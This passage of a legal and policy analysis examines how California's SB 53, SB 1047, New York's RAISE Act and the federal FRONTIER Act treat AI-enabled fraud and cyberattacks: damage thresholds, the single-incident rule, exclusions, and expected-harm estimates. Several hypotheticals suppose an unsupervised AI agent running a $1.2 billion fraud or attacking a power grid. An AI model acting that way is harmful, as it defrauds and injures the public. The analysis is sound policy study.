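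The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, health or safety "in the state", so the clause would probably not have covered an attack that blacked out only Texas. "Precise instructions" is also an awkward phrase for what hackers now get from models. If a model writes a working program that opens circuit breakers, the program consists of instructions to a computer, but "instructions for conducting" an attack sounds like guidance for a person. A court would probably still have counted the program, because it would be strange to include a step-by-step guide but not a finished tool.

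SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could also have covered some human-directed crime, because they applied to a model whose conduct would be "aiding and abetting" a crime if a human had done it. A person who knowingly writes malware for a hacker is aiding and abetting him. But the model also had to act with limited human involvement, and it is unclear whether that condition applied to the model's own conduct or to the whole crime. A model that wrote the malware alone in an hour after a single request would meet the condition on the first reading, but not on the second, because the hacker was in charge of the attack throughout. The first reading would also have covered a good deal of human-run fraud. No court will have to choose between the two readings, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York amended the RAISE Act.

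SB 53 was more direct in the summer of 2025, when its dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack, with no requirement that the model act alone. The September merger deleted the words "or assist in", which removed this danger from the law even though criminals and spies have already used AI to help with cyberattacks. The committee's list of narrowing changes doesn't mention this effect.

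The FRONTIER Act brings part of it back by adding "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its weapons item. A model that helps a person develop or release a cyber weapon is on the federal list, even if the person directs every step. But some hackers don't need a weapon. Someone who steals an engineer's password, logs in to a grid operator's control system and switches off substations with the operator's own software has released nothing that resembles one. Malware that destroys equipment is more clearly a cyber weapon. Phishing emails, lists of unpatched servers, and programs, also used by security testers, that exploit a single flaw fall in between. The bill defines neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack".

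Read literally, the requirement that the help be "not publicly available" might exclude every publicly released model. Anyone with a credit card can use a commercial chatbot, so in one sense all of its help is publicly available. The bill's separate exclusion for public information avoids this problem by comparing a model's output with sources "other than a foundation model", but the weapons item lacks those words. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the help as "not otherwise publicly available". The word "otherwise" suggests the sensible reading, that the help is not available apart from the model, although a court need not follow a summary.

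These details could matter nationwide because the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over the transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the federal list would largely displace the state ones. However, Trahan is rewriting the bill, and the term "cyber weapon" may be removed.

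### How much the model has to contribute

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, even conduct on the list counts only if the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model "materially contribute[s]" to the deaths or damage. "Storage" is included to cover stolen models. If a developer protects a model's files poorly and thieves copy them, the developer's storage has contributed to what the thieves do with the model.

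SB 1047 used the standard "caused or materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes an earlier version of the bill, expected judges to look in practice for a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without the developer's activities. The original RAISE Act applied a "substantially easier or more likely" test to harm inflicted by a human attacker.

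These tests can lead to different results on the same facts. Suppose a gang needs a piece of malware that any of three chatbots could write, and it uses one of them. A strict but-for test would clear that chatbot's developer, because without it the gang would have used another and the attack would still have happened. The result would be the same whichever chatbot the gang used. "Materially contribute" more naturally covers the chatbot that wrote the malware. Under New York's old wording, the result would depend on whether the comparison was with a world without that chatbot or without all three.

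None of the texts defines "materially". A model that finds the flaw an attacker uses to enter a network has surely contributed materially, and one that proofreads the attacker's ransom note has not. A model that saves a skilled hacker two weeks of a six-month project is much harder to classify. Those two weeks could be decisive if the target was about to fix the flaw, but otherwise irrelevant.

SB 53 also excludes certain risks from the definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act copies the exclusions almost word for word.

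The most important exclusion covers risks from information in the model's output that is also public, in a "substantially similar form", in some source other than a foundation model. SB 1047's rule about what an ordinary person could find elsewhere had a similar purpose, which the bill's summary describes as excluding easily searchable weapon recipes.

California's change of wording widened the exclusion in one respect and narrowed it in another. SB 53 drops SB 1047's reference to an "ordinary person", so an article in a specialist virology journal may count as publicly accessible even if few people could find or understand it. But SB 1047 would have let a developer point to a smaller AI model that gave the same answer, because the smaller one was not a "covered model". SB 53 doesn't allow this, because even a small general-purpose chatbot is a foundation model.

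The phrase "substantially similar form" probably matters more than either change. If a model combines forty papers into one plan for a particular laboratory, it has used only public facts, but the plan itself is not public in any similar form, so the exclusion probably wouldn't cover it.

The exclusion for publicly available information would matter for fraud if human-run fraud were ever added to the list. Scam scripts are easy to find online, so a model that recited one would add little, but a cloned voice that answers a pensioner's questions in real time does something no public document does. The exclusion also covers only information, not actions. If an agent drains a bank account using a well-known trick, its developer can't rely on the exclusion, even if the trick is in a textbook.

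Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little to SB 53, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion probably serves mainly to reassure developers, whose models are built into thousands of products. A developer isn't responsible for a factory's faulty control program merely because the factory also uses the developer's model to write reports.

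The last exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, appears in neither SB 1047's definition of critical harm nor the original RAISE Act's. Under this exclusion, a lawful U.S. military strike planned with a model's help is not a catastrophic risk, however many people it kills. The exclusion does not cover state governments or foreign armies. It also does not cover unlawful federal activity, so in a disputed case a developer would have to judge for itself whether the government was breaking the law.

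### Four schemes under three texts

The table shows how the final SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would treat four invented schemes. The assumptions are that the developer and its model are large enough for each text to apply, that the model's contribution was material, and that the power grid serves California.

| Scheme | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
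| People use cloned voices to steal $25 million | Out: the loss is below $500 million | Out: the loss is below $1 billion, and people supply the "oversight" | Out, for the same reasons |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion through a fake investment fund | In: "limited human oversight" and a crime that requires intent | In, if the fraud is a "single incident": "theft by false pretense" | In, on the same condition |
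| The same fund, with a human approving each step | Probably out: oversight is not "limited". Unsettled if approval is a formality or "aiding and abetting" applies | Out if the approval is "meaningful". Unsettled if it is a formality | The same as SB 53 |
| A human hacker uses a model's help to do $2 billion of damage to the grid | In, if the model gave "precise instructions" | Out: the hacker supplies the "oversight" | In, if the help was with a "cyber weapon" and was "not publicly available". Unsettled, because the bill defines neither term |

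The voice-clone fraud is the simplest case because the loss is too small to meet the threshold in any of the texts. Even if the gang had stolen fifty times as much, $1.25 billion, the fraud would not be among the conduct listed in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act as long as people made the calls and chose the victims.

The investment fraud run by the agent raises two problems under SB 53. An agent that sells a fake fund to thousands of people over several months may have caused thousands of incidents rather than one. If so, the law would not cover the loss, even though its list of crimes clearly includes this kind of fraud. The law also does not count a fall in the value of equity as lost property. If the agent sold shares in the fake fund, its developer might argue that the victims' shares had merely become worthless. The better answer is that the victims lost the cash they paid for shares that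 never had any value. The developer's argument would be stronger if the agent had talked people into overpaying for shares in a real company.

If a human approves each step, the legal result changes, even though the victims lose the same $1.2 billion in the same way and the model writes the same lies. The approvals show that a person knowingly took part in the crime, so the police have someone to arrest and other fraudsters have a reason to be afraid. When nobody supervises the agent, it may be hard to prove that anyone intended a theft, so deterrence is weaker. That is a reasonable argument for giving developers special duties over unsupervised crime, though it is less persuasive when the fraudster works from a country that won't extradite him.

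The grid attack is the most damaging of the four, but SB 53 doesn't cover it. It might if the hacker only chose the target and left an agent to find its own way in, since the agent's conduct might then lack meaningful supervision. As hackers hand over more of the work, SB 53 will cover more of their attacks, even if their aims and the damage stay the same.

The duties a developer escapes when a scheme is off the list depend on the law. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts SB 1047, which would have obliged developers to take steps against misuse of their models, with SB 53, which relies on published plans and reports. Under SB 1047, the list would have determined which harms a developer had to take reasonable care to avoid. Under SB 53, it determines which risks a large developer must describe, assess and report. It also limits SB 53's ban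 on misleading the public, which covers materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly exaggerated how well its model resists human hackers would probably not break that ban, though it might if its published safety framework made promises on the subject, and other laws against deception could apply.

When people commit fraud with AI, federal lawmakers have sought to punish those people. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that its sponsors later split up, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That draft would have doubled the fines for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), and it would have required developers to plan for catastrophes.

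For hacking, the gap in SB 53 is probably smaller in practice than in the text of the law. A developer must consider whether its model could attack a power grid unaided. A model that can do that can almost certainly help a person do it, so the same tests and some of the same safeguards will work for both. But if a model cannot carry out the attack alone, SB 53 does not require its developer to plan for a person using it to attack, even if it could save a skilled attacker months of work.

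## Why many small frauds do not add up to a catastrophe in law

A thief who takes $10,000 from each of 120,000 people has stolen $1.2 billion, well over the damage threshold in California's SB 53. But the law's special rules probably would not cover the risk of such thefts. SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, covers only deaths or damage "arising from a single incident", and on the most natural reading the thief has caused 120,000 incidents. New York's amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced have the same single-incident rule.

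The single-incident rule applies to deaths as well as money. A lawyer could argue from the grammar that the phrase "single incident" limits only property damage, but a court is unlikely to accept that. The list of covered conduct is attached to the same phrase, so on that reading the list wouldn't apply to deaths either, and the law would cover any 51 deaths to which a model had materially contributed. Sixty killings in sixty unconnected events therefore fall outside the law, as the thefts do. In practice the rule matters most for fraud, which nearly always causes its damage in small amounts.

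### What victims lose in a year

Victims reported $20.877 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That was 26% more than in 2024, and an average of $1 billion about every two and a half weeks. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the total.

Individual fraud losses are far smaller than $1 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 fraud complaints, so the average loss was about $39,000. Investment scams caused the largest total losses, at $8.6 billion according to IC3, or about $118,000 per complaint. Losing that much can ruin a family, but at the overall average of $39,000, it takes more than 25,000 frauds to reach $1 billion.

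Complaint figures understate losses, probably most of all for hacking. Security Point Break (2026) reports that IC3 received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million. That is about $9,000 each, which would barely pay for a few days of a specialist's time. The FBI attributes the low total to many victims leaving out downtime, lost business and repairs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) treats IC3's 2024 total of $16.6 billion as a lower bound on the harm, and the same caution applies to the newer figure.

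*Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) gives the most careful recent estimate of worldwide losses. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and noted that security companies may gain publicity from large numbers. They then built their own estimate from a UK government survey of businesses, a US academic survey of individuals and figures for security spending. Because most victims never file a complaint, surveys capture losses that complaint records miss, but extrapolating from two rich countries to the whole world adds a different error.

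In a technical report that was not formally peer reviewed, Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime, including online fraud as well as hacking, costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly, businesses lose or spend on recovery another $200 billion, and $100 billion goes to defence. The total leaves out business interruption, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and deaths. The measure under SB 53 would be different, since a company's spending on antivirus software is not "damage to, or loss of, property".

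Single disasters account for little of this total. The highest estimates of losses from WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself around the world in 2017, are about $10 billion, a fiftieth of the central yearly figure. A 0.2% increase in cybercrime would add $1 billion a year to that figure.

### How much of it involves AI

IC3 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. The share was higher for investment scams, at about 7% ($632 million of $8.6 billion, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*).

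These are the best official figures available, but they are weak evidence of what AI adds to fraud because they depend on victims mentioning AI. Someone who loses money to a fluent email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, and the FBI says the figures could be too low. They could also be too high in one respect, because a complaint about a fake fund that advertised "AI trading" would mention AI even if the fraudster never used any. The figures also cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend.

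A bigger problem is that the count doesn't measure uplift. If a gang used a cloned voice to defraud someone it would have defrauded anyway using a good actor, the $893 million includes that loss even though AI didn't cause it. The count also doesn't separate losses involving the frontier models that SB 53 covers from losses involving small voice-cloning tools that the law doesn't cover.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a larger estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. It puts the true American loss in 2025 at $148.2 billion and the part enabled by AI at $6.3 billion. This looks like a second source, but the group built its estimate on IC3's data. Its total is about seven times IC3's, and so is its AI figure, which leaves the AI share at about 4%. The estimate may be right about how many victims stay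 silent, but it adds no independent evidence about AI.

### Attempts, success rate and loss per success

Nobody can observe AI's contribution directly, so researchers estimate it with a model of the crime. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) introduced the idea behind this work, which is to limit risk itself. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. For example, a company might commit that its model will not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. SB 53's severity threshold gives a size of harm but describes the likelihood only as "material".

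Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds concern the harm that society cares about. But they also think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and treating the results as one consideration among several.

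One way to combine likelihood and size is to calculate the expected harm, the average loss over a period. Anterola and colleagues write it for each type of attack as

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the loss from each success. To find what AI adds, they calculate the harm with AI, subtract the harm without it, and add up the differences across all types of attack.

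In a hypothetical scam, fraudsters send 20 million messages a year, one in a thousand works, and each victim loses $10,000. AI then lets them send twice as many messages, and three in a thousand work because the messages are better and the fraudsters reply faster.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 20 million | 40 million |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Victims | 20,000 | 120,000 |
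| Loss per victim | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly loss | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Largest single loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Doubling the number of fraud attempts and tripling their success rate multiplies the total harm by six. Neither change would look dramatic in a test of the model, and the loss per victim stays the same. If each theft is a separate incident, that loss is all that counts under the single-incident rule.

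A yearly rule would also need its own definitions. For crimes that already exist, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, AI adds exactly $1 billion, so a rule for "more than" $1 billion would cover the scam only if it counted the total rather than the increase.

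In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) work through an example with 10 ransomware groups that each make 200 attacks a year. At a 6.4% success rate and $800,000 of damage per success, 128 attacks succeed and cause about $102 million of damage a year. To check the estimate against what such criminals earn, they calculated the ransom income it implied. This was about $210,000 a year for each gang member before costs, which they thought plausible but unexceptional. Such checks can catch absurd inputs, but they can't confirm that the success rate is 6.4% rather than 3% or 12%.

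### From a hacking test to a yearly dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues use the formula to convert the companies' thresholds for hacking ability to a common unit. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, while OpenAI's describes what a model can do, so an outsider can't easily tell which is stricter.

1. They start from the $500 billion estimate and divide it among ten kinds of attack, from bulk phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) to the compromise of a whole country's systems. Each kind gets a number of attempts, a success rate and an average loss.
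2. They assume that AI adds new attempts, between 2% and 20% depending on the kind of attack, and they assign those attempts a success rate.
3. For break-ins at large companies, they take the success rate from a test. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries, so they use 60%.
4. They add up the results and adjust them for how freely people can use the model.

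In the estimate for bulk phishing, AI adds 20% to a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, or 16 million more, and 12% of those succeed. That makes 1.92 million more victims and, at $10,000 each, $19.2 billion in added harm.

Across all ten kinds of attack, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in losses. About 73% of that comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud against businesses and ransomware against small firms, with average losses between $10,000 and $550,000. The table gives the results for different kinds of access. The range reflects only the uncertainty in the $500 billion estimate.

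| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The same, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

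To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of what it would be with open public access. The paper presents this as a target for auditors to test and does not claim that any company achieves it.

They also warn repeatedly that the inputs are illustrative. They chose the attempts, success rates and access adjustments themselves, and fitted the ten baseline figures to produce a total of $500 billion. The large share from petty crime therefore follows from their assumptions. They set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. They say the numbers should not guide decisions about releasing a model until someone has checked them independently.

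The 60% success rate used for break-ins at large companies is especially doubtful. The paper also estimates this rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, which gives 8.4%. It notes the sevenfold gap but does not resolve it. Using 8.4% would cut the contribution of these break-ins from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, though the total would stay above $50 billion.

Anterola and colleagues are confident that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm across the whole range of the baseline. This conclusion also holds if defenders cancel out all the harm from phishing and other common attacks. But the added harm falls to about $550 million if, in addition, the break-in success rate is 8.4% and the baseline is $100 billion. That combination of assumptions is pessimistic but not absurd.

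The dollar figure is also a poor way to identify dangerous models. A model that fails the network test every time would add nothing to the estimated harm from break-ins at large companies, but the total added harm would still be $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from common crime. A yearly limit of $1 billion would therefore catch almost any public model that helps with phishing as much as Anterola and colleagues assume, whether or not it could attack a company's network. They instead base their proposed threshold on the test. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could reliably complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, whatever the dollar estimate.

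They acknowledge that their yearly totals and SB 53's figure measure different things, so a total above $1 billion a year doesn't necessarily meet the legal threshold. In their table, only disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, two of the ten kinds of attack, have an average loss above $1 billion per success. Together they add less than $10 million of the $67.9 billion, about one part in 7,000. Because the table gives averages, some attacks of the other kinds would also exceed $1 billion, but the single-incident rule would still exclude nearly all the estimated harm.

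That tiny share depends on their assumption that AI gives the most sophisticated attackers almost no help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead examines programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and destroy data. It concludes that if frontier AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the most powerful kind of software exploit, the added damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Much of that could come from single outbreaks that each cause more than $1 billion in damage, which the law can count under the rule.

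### What counts as one incident

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", the kind of event a developer must report, but it does not define "incident" itself. The definition also leaves unclear where one incident ends and the next begins.

The number of victims can't settle whether harms count as one incident or many. WannaCry hit computers in many countries, but it is considered one incident because a single program spread without further decisions by anyone. An AI agent that runs a whole fraud campaign is similar in that one person gives one instruction, and the agent then finds victims, writes to them, answers their questions and moves the money. But it also resembles an ordinary fraudster, because it deals with each victim separately and each theft is complete in itself.

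Other areas of law also have to decide whether several losses count as one event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether two planes hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. In 2004, juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policies were worded differently. California's grand theft law lets prosecutors combine separate thefts, even from different victims, if they all belong to one plan. A court could apply that test to SB 53 and treat an AI agent's fraud campaign as one incident.

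But the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft bill, so a court would probably infer that it meant to exclude schemes. The theft law can also support the argument against combining losses, since it shows that California's legislators know how to write a rule for doing so when they want one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It counted "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and its item on crimes by a model applied to "conduct", which can last for months. An agent that stole $600 million from 60,000 people with little human oversight would have passed the bill's $500 million threshold, however many incidents the thefts counted as. But a series of cyberattacks on ordinary shops would not have counted under the cyberattack item, and it is unclear whether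 a court could have combined the conduct of one model working for many unrelated criminals.

If a court had to decide what counts as one incident under SB 53, the purpose of the special rules would be a better guide than the number of victims. The rules exist for harms that society can't safely learn about by experience. If an agent empties 100,000 bank accounts overnight, banks can't learn from the first theft in time to prevent the last, so it makes sense to treat the thefts as one incident. If the agent takes two years, banks and police have many chances to notice and respond. This test is still vague for a campaign of a week or a month, but it is at least based on the purpose of the rules.

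Uncertainty about what counts as an "incident" affects which risks a developer plans for. A developer has to consider whether its model could run a billion-dollar scheme if it reads the term broadly, but can leave autonomous fraud out of its plans almost entirely if it reads the term narrowly.

### Should the law add small losses together?

Lukosiute and colleagues give the strongest reasons for adding small frauds together. They observe that company safety frameworks concentrate on single large attacks, while cybercrime causes harm through many common ones. They argue that the combined harm could itself become a systemic risk by straining network defenders and eroding trust in online services. They also suggest that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names large-scale cyberattacks as a risk, could cover the scaling up of many smaller attacks.

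The moral argument is simpler. The victims of 25,000 average frauds together lose as much as a company hit by one billion-dollar attack, and they are probably less able to bear the loss. A company may have insurance and can often raise money, but a pensioner who has lost her savings to a fraudster usually can't.

Safety regulation in other industries supports this view more than SB 53 does. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set one limit on any individual's risk of death and another on accidents that kill groups of people, whereas SB 53 has only the second kind. They also explain that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, then replaced those limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. By the same logic, a limit on single incidents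 should be lower than a limit on a year's total if both are meant to give the same protection. A $1 billion limit on single incidents alone does not limit the total harm from smaller ones.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless offer a defence of the rule, arguing that risk thresholds for AI companies are especially justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no one further down the chain can be held accountable. Fraud usually meets neither condition. Banks, telephone companies and websites can intervene after the fraudster has used the model, and the fraudster has committed a crime. Shah and colleagues' "observe and mitigate" approach supports the same conclusion.

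Some of these later remedies work. Security Point Break reports that an IC3 team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft in 2025 and froze $679 million of it, a success rate of 58%. No similar remedy can undo a death. But the amount frozen is small beside the $20.877 billion that victims reported losing, so the remedy reaches only a minority of them.

Attribution is the hardest problem for a yearly rule. Investigators studying one attack can examine the code, the messages, and sometimes the developer's records of what the attacker asked, but they have no comparable evidence for a yearly total. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to reveal gradual increases caused by AI. One billion dollars is 0.2% of the estimated yearly total, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

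Responsibility would be just as hard to divide. If five companies' models each added $300 million of fraud, the total would be $1.5 billion, but each company would be below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in the choice of baseline for judging a model. If a company may assume that its competitors will release something similar, its own model seems to add little risk, and every company can use the same excuse.

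Another objection is that a yearly rule would cover too much. The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* considers a limit of $10 billion a year and notes that if cybercrime costs more than a trillion dollars, making attackers 1% more productive is enough to exceed it. Ordinary software improvements might do that, and the post questions whether anyone would ban them. This is a good objection to a rule that counts only harm. It is weaker against a rule that weighs harm against benefits, including the ways the same software helps defenders. Koessler and colleagues think any acceptable level of risk has to reflect such benefits. But estimating them would add another large uncertainty to a calculation that already has several.

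These difficulties are good reasons not to put a yearly total in a statute today, and they make the single-incident rule defensible as a trigger for legal duties. They don't show that the excluded harm is small or that developers have no part in it. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI's contribution in more direct signs than total losses, such as AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations. Developers also have records of how people use their models, information that the complaint figures don't include.

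## What governs scams and hacking below the threshold

Posing as a bank's fraud department to steal someone's savings is a serious crime whether or not a chatbot wrote the script. American law places the main duty on the scammer, lighter duties on the businesses he uses to reach victims and move their money, and almost none on the chatbot's developer.

### The criminal

The federal wire fraud statute covers anyone who devises a scheme to get money by lying and uses a phone call, email or other electronic message to carry it out. It sets no minimum loss, and the scheme doesn't have to succeed. The maximum prison term is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. Mail fraud is the equivalent crime by post, and bank fraud covers schemes to cheat a bank.

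The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits breaking into computers, damaging them, and extorting money by threatening to damage them or leak their data. Deliberately damaging a computer can become a felony once losses reach $5,000 in a year, and federal prosecutors can combine different victims' losses if the losses come from a related course of conduct. SB 53's damage threshold is $1 billion from a single incident. Congress could let prosecutors combine small losses because the Act deals with one offender at a time, so nobody has to divide a national total among several AI companies.

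Fraud and hacking crimes generally require intent, which protects developers. A company whose chatbot wrote a scam script did not intend to defraud anyone. It could be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if it knew of the crime and meant to help it succeed. Knowing that some unidentified users are criminals isn't enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their services like any other user. That was a civil case under an anti-terrorism law, but courts would probably reason similarly about a general-purpose chatbot.

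Victims who sue the developer also face obstacles. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets many of them sue the hacker but does not allow claims for negligent software design. They can still try a negligence claim under state law, but they would have to show that the developer owed a duty to a stranger and that the model made a difference to the crime.

### Companies that use AI or carry the calls

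A company that uses a model to deal with the public is generally responsible for what the model tells people. A lender whose chatbot misstates its interest rates, for example, can't blame the company that trained the model. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) predicts that most enforcement and litigation will focus on the conduct, controls and public statements of the organisation using the AI. The firm adds that prompts and model outputs have become a new source of evidence for prosecutors.

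The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Since April 2024 it has also had a rule against impersonating a business or a government agency. The rule matters largely because it lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds for victims. The Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of winning refunds in 2021. The fake bank call breaks the rule. A call in the cloned voice of the pensioner's grandson is still wire fraud, but it does not break the rule because he is neither a business nor an agency.

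In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have made it illegal to supply a tool to someone the supplier knew, or had reason to know, was using it for impersonation. The FTC gave AI platforms as an example, so the duty would have applied to AI developers. The agency has since become more lenient toward toolmakers. In December 2025 it cancelled the order from its 2024 case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, partly because of the burden on AI innovation.

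A 1991 law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that an AI-generated voice is artificial, so the restriction covers robocalls that use cloned voices. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FCC's reading of the law is natural, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, trial judges no longer have to follow it.

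In January 2024 a consultant arranged thousands of calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice, made with voice-cloning software, discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million under its rules against falsified caller ID, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Neither penalty applied to the software's maker.

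### The proposal to raise fines for fraud with AI

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have left this order of responsibility unchanged and raised the penalties on criminals. Its changes to penalties (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026) are less uniform than the doubling of fines that the press described. The table compares the draft with current law for an individual offender.

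| Offence | Maximum now | Draft, without AI | Draft, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | $250,000, 20 years | No change | $1 million, 20 years |
| Mail or wire fraud affecting a financial institution | $1 million, 30 years | $2 million, 30 years | Unclear: the AI clause gives $1 million, 20 years |
| Bank fraud | $1 million, 30 years | No change | $2 million, 30 years |
| Money laundering (main forms) | $500,000 or twice the sum involved, 20 years | No change | $1 million or three times the sum involved, 20 years |
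| Impersonating a federal official | $250,000, 3 years | No change | $1 million, 3 years |

Only the bank fraud entry fits the description exactly. The increase from $1 million to $2 million for mail and wire fraud applies only where the crime affects a financial institution and, as McGuireWoods also points out, applies with or without AI.

The draft does not raise any prison terms. It quadruples the maximum fine for ordinary fraud to $1 million, but a general sentencing law already allows a fine of twice what the criminal gained or the victims lost. Someone who steals $2 million can face a $4 million fine today, so the new maximum would matter only for thefts below $500,000.

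The clause for fraud affecting a bank may even reduce the penalty. Directly after the higher maximum for crimes that affect financial institutions, it adds a sentence setting a maximum of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison for any violation committed with AI. A defendant who used a chatbot could argue that the lower maximum applies. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and it would be easy to fix.

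Another problem is the phrase "with the assistance of artificial intelligence." The draft borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 law, and that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. An email program that suggests the next word would arguably qualify. If it did, the special penalty would soon apply to almost every fraud. The earlier bill on the same subject doubled the fine for defrauding financial institutions only when the criminal knowingly used AI, according to *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

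That earlier bill, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, dates from November 2025. Its Republican sponsor, Neal Dunn, argued that the law must keep up with advancing technology, according to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*. In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte included higher penalties for AI-enabled fraud in the American Leadership in AI Act, which *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes as a collection of more than 20 proposals. In June, the fraud proposal became a subtitle of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists fraud deterrence among the subjects the draft took from existing bipartisan bills.

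The fraud subtitle appears to have dropped out when the sponsors divided the draft. The developer rules became the FRONTIER Act, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as a framework for catastrophic risk, with nothing on fraud. Saxena reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the committee's Democrats, lists ten, and none of the titles concerns criminal penalties. The closest is the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. The Judiciary Committee handles criminal law, so the fraud provision was unlikely to go through the Science Committee.

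The original AI Fraud Deterrence Act is still in the Judiciary Committee. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it only as introduced, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 6306 (119th) Political Perspectives* shows no step after its referral to the committee. So of the June draft's catastrophe and fraud rules, only the catastrophe rules became a new bill with its own sponsors.

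Several other bills on scams are pending, and they differ in who would carry the duty:

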